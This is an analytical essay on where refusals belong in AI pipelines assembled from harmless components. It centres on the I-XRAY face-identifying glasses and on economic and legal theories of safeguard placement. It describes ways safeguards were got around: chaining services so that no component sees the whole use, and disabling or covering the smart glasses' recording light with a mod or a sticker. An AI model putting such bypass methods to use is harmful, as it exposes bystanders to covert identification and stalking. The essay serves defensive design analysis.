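# Where to place refusals in an AI pipeline built from harmless parts

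## How can harmless parts make a harmful AI system?

Many AI systems are pipelines of separately made components, where each component's output is the next one's input. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, a second adapts it into an app, and two hospitals supply the patient data. The paper counts this division of labour as a sign of a healthy industry, since it lowers costs and lets each firm specialise. It also lets somebody build a harmful system almost entirely from benign components, meaning parts whose ordinary use is lawful and harmless when considered alone. The maker of each part could design it to refuse some uses, but people disagree about which makers should do so, and the makers themselves are among those who disagree.

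I-XRAY is one such system. AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, two engineering students at Harvard, built it in 2024 and posted a video of themselves trying it on strangers. When the wearer of a pair of smart glasses looked at someone, a phone app showed that person's name and, if the search went well, their home address, phone number and relatives' names. The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes one encounter. Nguyen walked up to Kashif Hoda, who was waiting for a train near Harvard Square, and asked whether he was the person working on minority issues for Muslims in India. Hoda worked in biotechnology but had once been a journalist and had written about marginalised communities there. He was shocked, and didn't find out how Nguyen knew until a friend sent him the video a month later.

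The system works less well than the video suggests. Each identification took about a minute and a half, and by the students' own count the system worked on roughly a third of the people they tried. Belanger adds in *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds* that some of the claimed identifications are disputed. Still, the coding took only four days, and Nguyen said that "all the tools were there."

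### What each part contributed

The picture came from a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which people buy to take photos and video without reaching for a phone. They cost about $300, according to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*. Meta could see, at most, that a customer was streaming video over its social network. The recognition happened afterwards, on a computer unconnected to Meta. Meta's spokesman defended the company by pointing out that any camera or phone would have worked, and the students who built the system agree. *I-XRAY*, the document Nguyen and Ardayfio published alongside the video, says that any hidden camera would have had the same effect and that the system would be just as dangerous if smart glasses did not exist. That seems right about the identification, but it slightly understates what the glasses contributed. The students chose them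 because they look like ordinary spectacles, and a person who does not know that a camera is there has no reason to turn away.

Next, the students used PimEyes, a search engine that takes a photo of a face and returns web pages showing the same face. A basic subscription costs about $30 a month. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) describes how a user could photograph somebody in a courthouse, upload the picture and find links that lead to the person's identity. Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site* reports that the owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, thinks people should search only for their own faces or those of people who have consented. PimEyes could see the photo and the account that uploaded it, but could not tell from them whether the person pictured had agreed to the search or what the user would do with the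 links. The company says it does not "identify" anyone and only points to pages. That is literally true, but a name is often a click or two away, as a CNN reporter found when she uploaded selfies of herself and of consenting friends and colleagues, in a story carried by ABC 17 News as *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*.

I-XRAY used a language model for the work the reporter did by hand. The model read the text of the pages and inferred a name and an occupation. Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?* identifies it as ChatGPT. Extracting facts from untidy text is a very ordinary use of such a model, and the provider would have seen only some web text and a question about whom it described. It never had to receive an image of the stranger's face. The builders fairly credit the language model with making the system fully automatic. A patient person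 could already get from a face to a name, but someone with I-XRAY could identify one stranger after another, each in the time it takes a train to arrive.

The address came from a people-search site, a data broker's site that returns addresses, phone numbers and relatives for a name. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, lists what one such company sold, including age, address history, relatives, neighbours, marriages, bankruptcies and home value. Experian's *What Are People Search Sites?* gives everyday reasons for using one, such as looking up an old friend or checking on a potential roommate or a first date. The site received a name in a search box, as it does from every other customer. It added the address, the part of the result that lets a stranger turn up at someone's door. It is also unclear who could have refused the search. Krebs on Security (2024) looked up the registration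 of the site the students used and found a Chinese cloud company's name and no sign of the owner.

The students' own program joined these services. It found faces in the video, passed material from one service to the next and sent the result to a phone. The services were already available, and the students added the idea of using them as one system. "We just had the idea to combine them together," Nguyen said.

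### Five layers

A safeguard in a system like this can sit at any of five layers. The hardware captures or plays something in the physical world; in I-XRAY, it was the glasses. The foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many different products run, and a safeguard at this layer is something the model itself has learned to do. The API is the interface through which other people's software uses a model or service that runs on the provider's computers. A provider at this layer can have information that the model lacks, such as which account is sending requests and how often. The application joins the components and faces the user, and in I-XRAY the students wrote it. The data source holds the facts, such as faces, recordings or addresses.

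Real products can belong to more than one of these layers. A face search engine is both a hosted service that can close accounts and a data source that can delete someone from its index of faces. ChatGPT is an application built by the company that trained its foundation model. Meta made the glasses and also ran the network that carried their video. A layer can also be missing. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the developer's further involvement, so no API provider stands between the model and its user.

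Other authors divide the chain differently. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, separates model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers, and says the last three get too little attention. Its scheme starts from the model, which suits its subject but leaves no obvious place for a camera or a public records site. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also uses the term "layers", but for successive defences around AI models, from training through to monitoring after release, so that one can catch what another misses. The developer and the companies deploying its model can coordinate those defences. But the owners of I-XRAY's five layers had no common design, and PimEyes had no reason to know that the glasses were involved.

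### Four ways to refuse

Refusal here means any safeguard that stops a component from carrying out its step. It includes a chatbot declining a request, which is the usual sense of the word, as well as a blocked account or a disabled camera.

A component can refuse a single input. For example, a language model might decline to name the person described in a bundle of web pages. Neither The Star nor Context mentions any component refusing the students' requests.

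A provider can refuse a user. For example, PimEyes shut the students out for uploading photos of people without consent, but only after the video had spread worldwide.

The holder of data can refuse everyone access to it, without judging any user's motives. Belanger reports that I-XRAY failed to identify Joseph Cox, a reporter at the news site 404 Media, because he had opted out of PimEyes. The opt-out protected only Cox, though, and he had to know that PimEyes existed to use it.

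Finally, a component can warn the person affected. The recording light on the Meta glasses is one such warning, but Hoda did not notice it. A warning fits the definition only loosely, because the camera keeps filming. It leaves refusal to the person being filmed, who has to see the light, understand it and be free to walk away. Stricter hardware can itself refuse. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a smart-glasses prototype that masks bystanders' whole bodies before the footage leaves the device and restores them only with consent.

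### Where the harm comes from

A single dangerous tool is easier to stop than a system like I-XRAY, because one company owns the tool, knows what it does and can choose not to sell it. Meta, for example, built an early prototype of face-recognising glasses but held the feature back over legal and ethical concerns. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, the first news report on I-XRAY, observed that the students had built what the big companies refused to release. Meta's decision did not stop the students, because all they needed from Meta was the glasses, which it had already sold them.

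Hopkins and colleagues model a supply chain as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), in which each node *v* in *V* is a component and an edge runs from one node to another when the second depends on the first. Suppose that the maker of *v* knows the graph only up to *m* steps upstream. That maker cannot see how components further back interact, and parts that look "innocuous when considered independently" may do far more harm together. Their graph includes only models and datasets, and their analysis looks only upstream. I-XRAY requires looking downstream as well, because PimEyes could not tell where the photo came from or where its links were going. The data moved from face to page to name to address, but every step ran through the students' program. Each service dealt only with that program, so it could not see even the neighbouring component in the chain.

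Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They argue that risk may arise from the interaction of technologies rather than from any one supplier's decision, that it may not appear until someone uses the system, and that no single actor has the complete picture. They focus on banks and other regulated firms, which may not know the weaknesses of the AI they buy. In I-XRAY, by contrast, the users understood the system perfectly well, but the suppliers did not know what they were supplying. Reed and colleagues use the word "recipient" for a person who experiences an AI system's action without any part in producing it. Hoda, who had no account with any of the companies and had accepted nobody's terms, was a recipient.

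Obscurity is only part of the problem. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) borrows from Hopkins and colleagues the image of a blended soup, in which the ingredients of an AI system run together until nobody can audit them separately. That describes a model trained on another model's data. In I-XRAY, the camera, the search engine and the public records site stayed separate, and an outsider can say exactly what each did, but the company behind each part can still point to another part. Interviews with engineers by Widder and Nafus in 2023, as summarised in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), suggest that modular work generally has this effect, since people take responsibility for the component they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. The companies' replies to I-XRAY fit the pattern. Meta pointed to the face recognition software, and Gobronidze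 told Context that responsibility for content lies with the sites that publish it, not with the search engine that indexes them.

Even the combination is not harmful in itself. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the New York Times that such glasses would help him learn the names of 100 students every semester. The builders suggested matching unidentified patients to their medical records, or helping people with Alzheimer's disease recognise their families. Hoda said that he would have agreed to appear in the video if the students had asked. The same glasses would then have sent the same picture through the same services and returned the same facts, and there would have been little to object to. The difference would have been his consent, which does not appear in the photo, the web pages or the name. A component that inspects only its own input therefore cannot tell whether he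 consented. It can guess from circumstances, ask for proof, or refuse the whole category of use, including uses like Waldo's.

Nguyen told a Harvard class that he and Ardayfio had broken some companies' terms of service but no law. Massachusetts does not forbid identifying people by face recognition, though it does forbid recording conversations without consent, as the law professor Woodrow Hartzog pointed out.

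### Why the builders kept it back

The students, Nguyen and Ardayfio, could see the whole system, which the suppliers could not, and they too refused, by not releasing it. They write that they built it to show what glasses, face search, language models and public databases could already do, not for people to use. Henkel and Kremer report in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* that the pair took a month to decide whether to post even the video. The students kept the code private and attached a guide to removing oneself from face search engines and people-search sites. The first version of their document named the technologies in the pipeline. In the later version they withhold the list, citing public security and privacy, and invite researchers to write to them instead.

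Ardayfio defended publishing the video by estimating that the people who might misuse such a system were several orders of magnitude fewer than those who now knew the tools existed, a group he put in the tens of millions. This comparison ignores how much harm each person could do or prevent. One stalker with an address can do more damage than a great many viewers can prevent if they watch the video and do nothing. However, the tools were on sale to anyone before the students used them, and Nguyen said that almost nobody they had spoken to beforehand had heard of PimEyes. Without the video, those people would have remained exposed without knowing it.

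Withholding the code is easier to defend, though it prevents less misuse than it seems to. It stops people who cannot program from running I-XRAY, but it does little to stop anyone who can repeat four days' work, and Ardayfio told Context that people would definitely try.

### Voice cloning and scraping

Voice cloning means making synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of that person. An interview or holiday video, a cloning service used mostly for audiobooks and dubbing, and an ordinary telephone can together be used to impersonate someone. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reports a case in which the voice belonged to a real sheriff. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) covers an alleged fraud of about $129 million, and Free Press Journal's *US Indicts 3 For Using AI Deepfakes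 To Impersonate CEOs & Lawyers* says that the accused allegedly used generated voices as well as images, against thousands of companies. Unlike face search, cloning has two victims, the person whose voice is copied and the person who believes it. A cloning service can also do something PimEyes can't, which is to have the voice's owner speak as part of a consent check, a step meant to establish that they have agreed to the cloning.

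Scraping is the automated copying of web pages or profiles in bulk, and ordinary search engines use it to index the web. In I-XRAY it happened at more than one point. Context describes PimEyes as scraping images from the internet, and the students' program scraped the pages that PimEyes found. Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, wants almost every human being in its database, and Belanger notes that it was fined $33 million for privacy violations. Each scraped page may be harmless on its original site. A staff photo on an employer's site tells visitors who works there, and the employee was probably content with that. Once a scraper has copied the photo into an index of faces, a stranger can use it to identify the employee, which neither the employee nor the employer expected. The site's operator saw only a visitor loading a page, perhaps years before the search.

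## What makes one layer a better place to refuse than another?

A refusal by the camera, the face search engine, the language model or the people-search site would have broken I-XRAY's chain, but some of those refusals would have been much more useful than others. A refusal might have inconvenienced many people who had good reasons for using the tool, or delayed the students by only an afternoon while they switched to a rival product. Six properties of a layer explain most of the difference.

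### Six tests for a layer

Visibility is the information that reaches a layer about what the user wants and whether the person affected has agreed. It varies between layers. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while users know their own purposes best. A voice-cloning service with a consent check has better visibility than PimEyes had. Decisions at a layer with poor visibility rely on guesswork, and a better filter helps little when the relevant facts are missing.

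Coverage is the share of harmful uses that pass through a component before it starts refusing. Substitution is switching, after that component refuses, to another that will do the same step. A face search engine could handle nearly every amateur's search today and still achieve little by refusing, if an equally good rival would search the same photo for the same price. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses do badly on both measures, because people can also film strangers with a phone, and anyone whose glasses refused could use one instead.

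A false refusal stops a legitimate use, such as Waldo learning his students' names. The number of false refusals depends on how much ordinary work a component does, and a language model that extracts facts from text does nearly all ordinary work.

People find ways around safeguards, so it also matters whether the operator can fix them after release. A company that runs a service on its own computers can quickly update its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

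Finally, the operator has to want to refuse, or someone has to be able to compel it. A company that makes its money from face searches has a reason to allow them. A court or regulator might force it to refuse, but would first have to find the company, and the people-search site in I-XRAY showed no sign of an owner. A government that can order a layer to turn away stalkers can also order it to turn away dissidents. Clark and Blumenthal (2000), in *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, observe that most people raised with free speech side with the users when a repressive government wants to block "dissidents", but become less sure when the word is "terrorist".

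Lawyers and network engineers were debating where to put safeguards long before AI pipelines like I-XRAY existed. Three of their theories are relevant to these tests, though none fits such a pipeline very well.

### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked which functions belong in a communications network and which belong in the programs that use it. Their main example is moving a file from computer A to computer B without damage. The disk at A can misread the file, either computer can make a mistake while copying it or crash halfway, and the network can lose or alter packets carrying it. Checking every packet in the network catches only the network's errors, so the file transfer program still has to read the finished copy back from B's disk, compare its checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) with the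 original's, and start again if they differ. That comparison also catches the network's errors, so the packet checks add nothing to correctness.

Saltzer and colleagues argue that if a function depends on what the application knows, only the application can complete it. They call this the end-to-end argument. Lower layers are also shared by many applications, so those that don't need the function still bear its overhead, and lower layers may have less information than the layers above. Saltzer and colleagues still see a limited role for them. If a network drops one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives whole only about 37% of the time, and that chance falls exponentially as files get longer. Some checking inside the network then avoids a lot of repeated effort, even if the checking is imperfect.

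This reasoning suggests putting refusals in the application. A camera or a language model serves many other programs, and a strict rule there would burden all of them to stop a few. People who argue that safety is not a property of models make much the same case. This is good advice for a hospital that wants to match unidentified patients to their records, because the hospital's own software can check who is asking and why, while the language model inside it can't.

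Putting the refusal in the application doesn't help with I-XRAY, because the students wrote the application. Checking a file at its destination works because both ends want the file to arrive intact. Clark and Blumenthal note that the original end-to-end examples all assume such cooperation. They write that nobody can compel suspected terrorists to use "only law-abiding software" so that others can eavesdrop on them. Saltzer and colleagues had already allowed that a network might encrypt everything automatically, in case "a misbehaving user or application program" tries to leak information. They treat this as a different requirement from the encryption that an application does for its own benefit. A refusal aimed at the application's author is the same kind of requirement as automatic network encryption, and it has to sit somewhere the author doesn't control.

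Clark and Blumenthal say that the data must pass through such a control point, and that enough of the data must be visible there to make a decision. These conditions are coverage and visibility. They also think that a control in the user's own software can be good enough even if some people bypass it. Their example is a web browser that tracks taxable purchases. Some people would get a modified browser that didn't track them, and the government could estimate the lost tax and decide whether to accept the loss.

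Clark and Blumenthal later revised the theory in *The end-to-end argument and application design*. They propose replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", so that a function belongs wherever the people relying on it can trust the operator to perform it. *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, by Moors, also uses trust as a criterion for placing a function. By this criterion, the right place may be in the middle. A mail server can detect spam better than the recipient's computer by comparing messages sent to many people, and a search service has a similar advantage if it notices one account uploading fifty different faces. But in Clark and Blumenthal's version, the people using the application decide whom to trust. Hoda wasn't a user, and the students' trust in every component they chose didn't protect him.

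### The least-cost avoider

Accident law has a theory that does take account of people like Hoda. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), summarising Calabresi's earlier work in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, say that for efficiency the law should put the cost of an accident on the least-cost avoider, the party that can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm. When nobody is sure who that party is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily induce the right party to act. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi wanted to minimise the total of three costs: accidents and their prevention, the spreading of risk, and the administration of the system. Because administration counts towards the total, a long inquiry to identify the least-cost avoider can raise the total it was meant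 to reduce.

The least burdensome way to prevent I-XRAY's intrusions was for the students to leave strangers alone. A stalker could do the same, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so the question becomes which supplier could have prevented the harm with the least burden. Meta could have prevented the filming only by restricting a camera that its other customers use innocently. PimEyes sells face searches, the step that mattered, so it could have concentrated its checks there. The theory therefore favours placing the refusal at PimEyes rather than Meta, which seems right. The fallback rule suits an API provider, which can write conditions into its contracts with the companies that build on its model. It would have done little in I-XRAY, where the students dealt with each supplier separately and no supplier could use a contract to put pressure on another.

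The analogy with accidents fails mainly because a stalker acts on purpose. When a factory fits a guard to a saw, the injury it prevents doesn't happen on another saw instead. But a stalker refused by one search engine may try another, and then the first company has paid for a precaution that made nobody safer. The relevant figure is therefore the cost per harm that stays prevented. Liability also depends on the victim finding out, and a stalker is unlikely to publish a video as the students did.

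A pipeline may also have several parties who could each reduce the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the economics of accident law to argue that a party facing no liability tends to invest too little in prevention. It points out that contracts divide losses between a model's provider and the company deploying it, but not for the benefit of the person harmed. It concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures at each layer.

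Lawmakers have begun to assign liability across the layers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that, in certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also reaches component makers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says it makes manufacturers of defective components and software strictly liable, so a victim need not prove carelessness. But "defective" is an awkward word for a benign component such as PimEyes, which found the faces its makers had designed it to find.

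### Gatekeeper liability

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) considers people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it but could stop it by withdrawing their help. Gatekeeper liability penalises them if they don't. He had in mind professionals such as lawyers and accountants, whose clients need their cooperation to carry out a fraud, but a telephone company that carries a scammer's call could also count as a gatekeeper. Of the three theories, this is the closest to the problem of refusals, because a component that refuses is withholding its cooperation.

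*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing this duty. First, the misconduct must be serious, and ordinary penalties must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to intervene. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoer, which is a demanding form of the substitution test. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counts the harm to innocent third parties, and false refusals are the obvious example here.

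How much a gatekeeper can do depends on how well it knows its clients. In Kraakman's terms, as Zittrain summarises them, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, while a chaperone has a close enough relationship with a client to supervise it. An accountant who has worked on a company's books for years can be a chaperone, but PimEyes knows only a customer's subscription and some photos, so it can at most be a bouncer, as it was when it shut the students out.

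One difficulty is that gatekeeper liability helps enforce prohibitions that already exist. If Nguyen was right that he and Ardayfio broke no law, PimEyes had no legal wrong to prevent, and a legislature would have to outlaw what the pair did before it could sensibly punish a company for assisting.

Liability can also discourage a gatekeeper from monitoring. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reviews an argument by Arlen about firms that are liable for whatever their employees do. Closer monitoring lets such a firm prevent more misconduct, but it also turns up evidence that makes the firm more likely to pay for the rest, so the firm may prefer to monitor less. Two American defamation cases in Zittrain's history show how this could happen online. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a passive distributor of a newsletter because it believed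 that CompuServe couldn't screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy called itself family-oriented and screened its message boards, so screening had increased its legal risk. Congress reversed the result by statute the following year. Kraakman suggests a negligence rule, which penalises a firm only for failing to take reasonable steps. Under that rule, however, a careful firm pays nothing for the harm that still gets through, so it has less reason to limit a risky line of business.

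Sometimes there is no gatekeeper. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, whose software let people share music files. Zittrain writes that the company's defeat had no practical effect on the use of such software, because the newer networks often had no central service to shut down. He expected regulators to turn to the programmers and ask them to write software that they could recall or modify after installation. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty. Zittrain found the prospect unappealing, understandably, since anyone able to disable a scammer's copy of a program could also disable everyone else's.

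### A simple model

Some of the tests can go into a short calculation:

Harm stopped = *H* × *c* × *d* × (1 − *s*)

False refusals = *L* × *c* × *f*

Here *H* is the number of harmful uses, *L* is the number of legitimate ones, and *c* is coverage. Of the uses that reach the component, it refuses a share *d* of the harmful ones (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the legitimate ones (the false refusal rate). The share of blocked users who switch to a substitute is *s*.

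Suppose, using invented numbers, that people run a face-identifying pipeline 10,000 times, 50 times for harmful purposes and 9,950 times for legitimate ones. One safeguard is in a device and another is in a search service.

| | Device | Search service |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (*c*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share who switch (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Harmful uses refused | 9 | 24 |
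| Harmful uses stopped for good | 4.5 | 18 |
| False refusals, if *f* is 0.02 | about 40 | about 159 |

The device is much better at recognising a harmful use, but it stops only a quarter as many. Its advantage in detection happens to cancel out its disadvantage in switching, because *d* × (1 − *s*) is 0.45 in both columns, so the whole difference is due to coverage. Coverage multiplies false refusals as well, and each safeguard wrongly refuses about nine people for every harmful use it stops. Moving the refusal to a busier layer stops more harmful uses but leaves that ratio unchanged. To lower the ratio, an operator has to detect harmful uses better, lower its rate of false refusals or leave people with fewer places to switch to.

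Most of the search service's refusals are wrong because harmful uses are rare. It refuses only one legitimate user in fifty, but legitimate uses outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so about 159 of its 183 refusals are false. A stricter filter might raise *d* to 0.9 and *f* to 0.1. It would then stop 27 harmful uses instead of 18, but make 796 false refusals instead of 159. That could still be worthwhile, because a false refusal might mean Waldo spends an hour with a class list, whereas one harmful use might bring a stalker to someone's home. The formulas give only the number of cases, so somebody still has to decide how much each kind matters.

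The result is also sensitive to *s*. The search service would do less good than the device if more than about 81% of the people it blocks went elsewhere. That share is probably the hardest number to measure, because people who switch disappear from the operator's records. If every comparable search engine began to refuse, *s* would fall for all of them, even if none improved its filter.

The model leaves out some things that matter. It gives each component the same share of harmful uses as of legitimate ones, which would be wrong for a camera sold for secret filming. It counts a block as a complete failure if the user switches, even to a slower or less accurate substitute. Legitimate users can switch too, so some false refusals are only a nuisance. Most seriously, the model treats all harmful users alike. Those who bother to switch may well be the most dangerous, and in that case 18 uses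 stopped would overstate the benefit.

### When safeguards at several layers add up

In the example, 40 harmful uses reach the search service, which misses 16. Suppose those 16 go on to a language model with its own check, which also has a detection rate of 0.6. Ignoring switching, the share of harmful uses that gets past both checks is (1 − *d*₁) × *q*, where *d*₁ is the search service's detection rate and *q* is the share of its misses that the language model also misses. If the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, *q* is 0.4 and only 6.4 of the 40 get through. If the language model fails on exactly the cases the search service missed, *q* is 1 and all 16 get through.

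The second check has a downside in either case, and the downside may be larger just when the check is useful. If each check wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate users and their mistakes are unrelated, false refusals rise from about 159 to about 315.

The components of I-XRAY would tend to miss the same cases, because they would all be relying on the same evidence, and none of the material that passed between them showed consent. A check on something different, such as the account's history or a recording of the person agreeing, is more likely to catch what the others missed. Such a check can help even if it isn't very good. Two checks that each catch half of the harmful uses and fail independently let 25% through, while two that each catch 70% but miss the same cases let 30% through.

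Operators can also weaken one another's safeguards by relying on them. Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at M.I.T., where gateway computers connected several local networks. The system checked each packet on every hop from one gateway to the next. Programmers knew this, assumed that the network was reliable, and added no check of their own. But nothing protected the data while it was stored inside a gateway, so the checks missed the errors when one gateway developed a fault and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million. Source files of an operating system passed repeatedly through the faulty gateway, and their owners had to compare the corrupted files with old printouts by hand.

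The same thing could happen to refusals. If the search service and the language model's provider each relaxed their filters because they trusted the other's, and both detection rates fell from 0.6 to 0.3, then 19.6 of the 40 harmful uses would get through. That is more than the 16 that the search service's original filter would have missed on its own. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, argues that earlier legal theory overlooked this kind of dependence among the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a transaction.

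Relying on another layer is reasonable if that layer is dependable and its failures come to light. Clark and Blumenthal give the example of email, whose designers built the relay servers to a high standard and left out any confirmation from the final recipient. They also describe a volunteer in Africa whose mail server often crashed or lost messages. Its users noticed that mail was going missing, so they began numbering their messages in the subject line and confirming the numbers by return. When a safeguard fails to refuse a stalker, the failure is unlikely to be reported, because the user has what he wanted and the victim usually knows nothing about it. An operator who depends on another company's safeguard therefore has to test it and can't wait for complaints.

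## Do safeguards built into the hardware hold?

A stricter safeguard backs up the recording light that Hoda missed. If the glasses detect that something is covering the light, the camera won't record. Neither safeguard depends on what the wearer is filming or why. The refusal only keeps the light visible, and it is still up to bystanders to object. This is a simpler job than most safeguards have, yet Meta had to repair this one twice in the summer of 2026.

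### The recording light

Meta's first camera glasses, the Ray-Ban Stories of 2021, had a light but could not detect whether someone had covered it. Regulators in Ireland and Italy questioned whether the light was adequate, and Meta made it blink in Europe, according to Techwalla's *Ray-Ban Meta Recording Light Removal*. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses of 2023 had a larger light and a sensor to detect a cover. UploadVR's *Meta Is Improving Its Smart Glasses Privacy LED Tampering Detection* reports that every model except the Stories has this sensor. So when Meta (2026) dates the check to its "second generation" of glasses, it evidently means the 2023 model, not the later Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2).

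In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who disabled the recording light for a fee and had customers around the country. The altered glasses looked new and otherwise worked as before. Gizmodo's *A Quick $60 Dollar Mod Will Let Creeps Evade Meta Ray-Bans’ Privacy* recounts that 404 Media bought a pair to test, and that the only outward sign of the alteration was a broken seal on the box. Meta replied that tampering broke its terms of service and that it had introduced "tamper detection" with the Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

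By June 2026, the journalist Joanna Stern had found people in 30 US states offering the same service as the hobbyist. She had one of them alter her own glasses, which then recorded without anyone nearby noticing. IPVM, a publication that tests surveillance equipment, tried altered glasses with the firmware (the device's built-in software) that Meta had released in May, and both generations of Ray-Ban Meta still recorded. According to Techwalla's summary of both investigations, some providers reported eight or nine inquiries a day.

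Meta responded in July with a mandatory update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light. UploadVR notes that the update also applies to glasses altered before its release. Only the camera stops working, but Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* points out that glasses with no display aren't good for much without a camera. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services and says it takes legal action against the sellers, though UploadVR found the legal grounds unclear.

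Later that month, a reporter hid the recording light on a second-generation pair of Meta glasses with a cheap sticker, as described in Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature*. The glasses gave no warning, and the light was undetectable outdoors. Meta told the reporter that it was exploring ways to detect such products.

The next fix, on 27 August, corrected a more basic flaw. The glasses had checked the light only at the start of a recording, so the camera kept running if the wearer covered the light afterwards, but now it stops, as Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) explains. Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, observes that the glasses must therefore keep checking for as long as the camera runs, which uses power, and that Meta has not published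 how often they check or whether every model behaves the same way.

### Had Meta already fixed it?

Some of these dates are hard to reconcile with earlier accounts. According to Techwalla, Meta stated in October 2024 that its glasses had tamper detection, and IPVM described the January 2025 firmware, version 12, as a patch that would stop a recording if someone blocked the light partway through. Yet Meta released a fix for that same problem 19 months later. For version 12, Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) list only better and faster responses to voice commands. This is little proof that the patch was missing, because the notes for version 26, the July 2026 update, don't mention the light either. Version 12 may have contained a check that didn't work or that a later version broke, or IPVM's description may be wrong.

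The rest of the contradiction comes from the phrase "tamper detection", which could refer to several different abilities. Since 2023, Meta's glasses have refused to start recording when the light is covered. In July 2026 they began to refuse when the light is destroyed, and in August they began to stop recording if somebody covers the light partway through. IPVM tested glasses with a destroyed light, so its result doesn't contradict a claim about covered lights. Meta's October 2025 statement was accurate about a piece of tape, but the reporters had asked about a modification that the glasses could not yet detect. Anyone who read the statement as an answer to the reporters' question would have been misled.

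Software can detect that a light has stopped reporting its status if it is programmed to check for the report. Techwalla was too pessimistic when it argued that software-level detection faced a "structural limit" because software could not detect the absence of a part meant to report its own status. Within weeks, Meta's update was disabling cameras on altered glasses.

### What the September figure can show

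Capelouto (2026) reported the results on 1 September in *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*. Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables division, estimated that people had tampered with less than a tenth of a percent of the glasses sold, but Meta gave no exact count. Capelouto appears to have calculated the "thousands" in the headline from sales, which reached 7 million pairs in 2025 alone; a tenth of a percent of that is 7,000.

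The July update clearly had an effect. Altered glasses still recorded in May, but by September thousands of owners had lost the use of their cameras. Meta could do this because it kept control of the software after the sale, which gives such hardware an advantage over a camera that never receives updates.

It's less clear how much secret filming the update prevented, because Meta can count only the tampering it detects. Suppose Meta had detected 7,000 tampered pairs. If that were half of all tampered pairs, the total would be 14,000, and if it were a tenth, the total would be 70,000. Nobody outside Meta knows the real share, and Meta may not know it either, since glasses fitted with an accessory like the one Engadget tested report a working light. Pairs without the update would also be missing from the count.

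Even the lowest of those detection rates would leave 99% of the glasses sold in 2025 unaltered, so Himel is probably right that most owners leave the light alone. But most owners never wanted to film a stranger secretly, so their behaviour isn't evidence about the people who do. If one owner in a thousand alters the glasses, those owners could be a small part of the group that wants to film secretly or nearly all of it. A single altered pair can also film any number of strangers, and UploadVR reports that some owners have used such glasses to make videos for social media. A count of altered glasses therefore doesn't measure the share of attempted secret recordings that the safeguard stopped.

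Himel, however, argued in a post that Kuo quotes that the lengths to which people go to defeat the light show that "our efforts are working". Kuo replies that using a two-dollar sticker is not going to great lengths. Himel has a point about casual misuse. A teenager who has to order an accessory, or pay a stranger and risk losing the camera, may not bother, and Meta's figure doesn't include people who are put off in this way. But $60 probably won't deter a stalker who is prepared to follow someone home.

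### What a working light leaves out

A light can also fail without any tampering, as it did with Hoda. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses but is reportedly*, reports that critics doubt people recognise the light or can see it well in daylight. Meta says it tested the brightness for daytime use, and it has since started an advertising campaign to teach the public what the light means. The company considers it impractical to use a sound loud enough for bystanders to hear.

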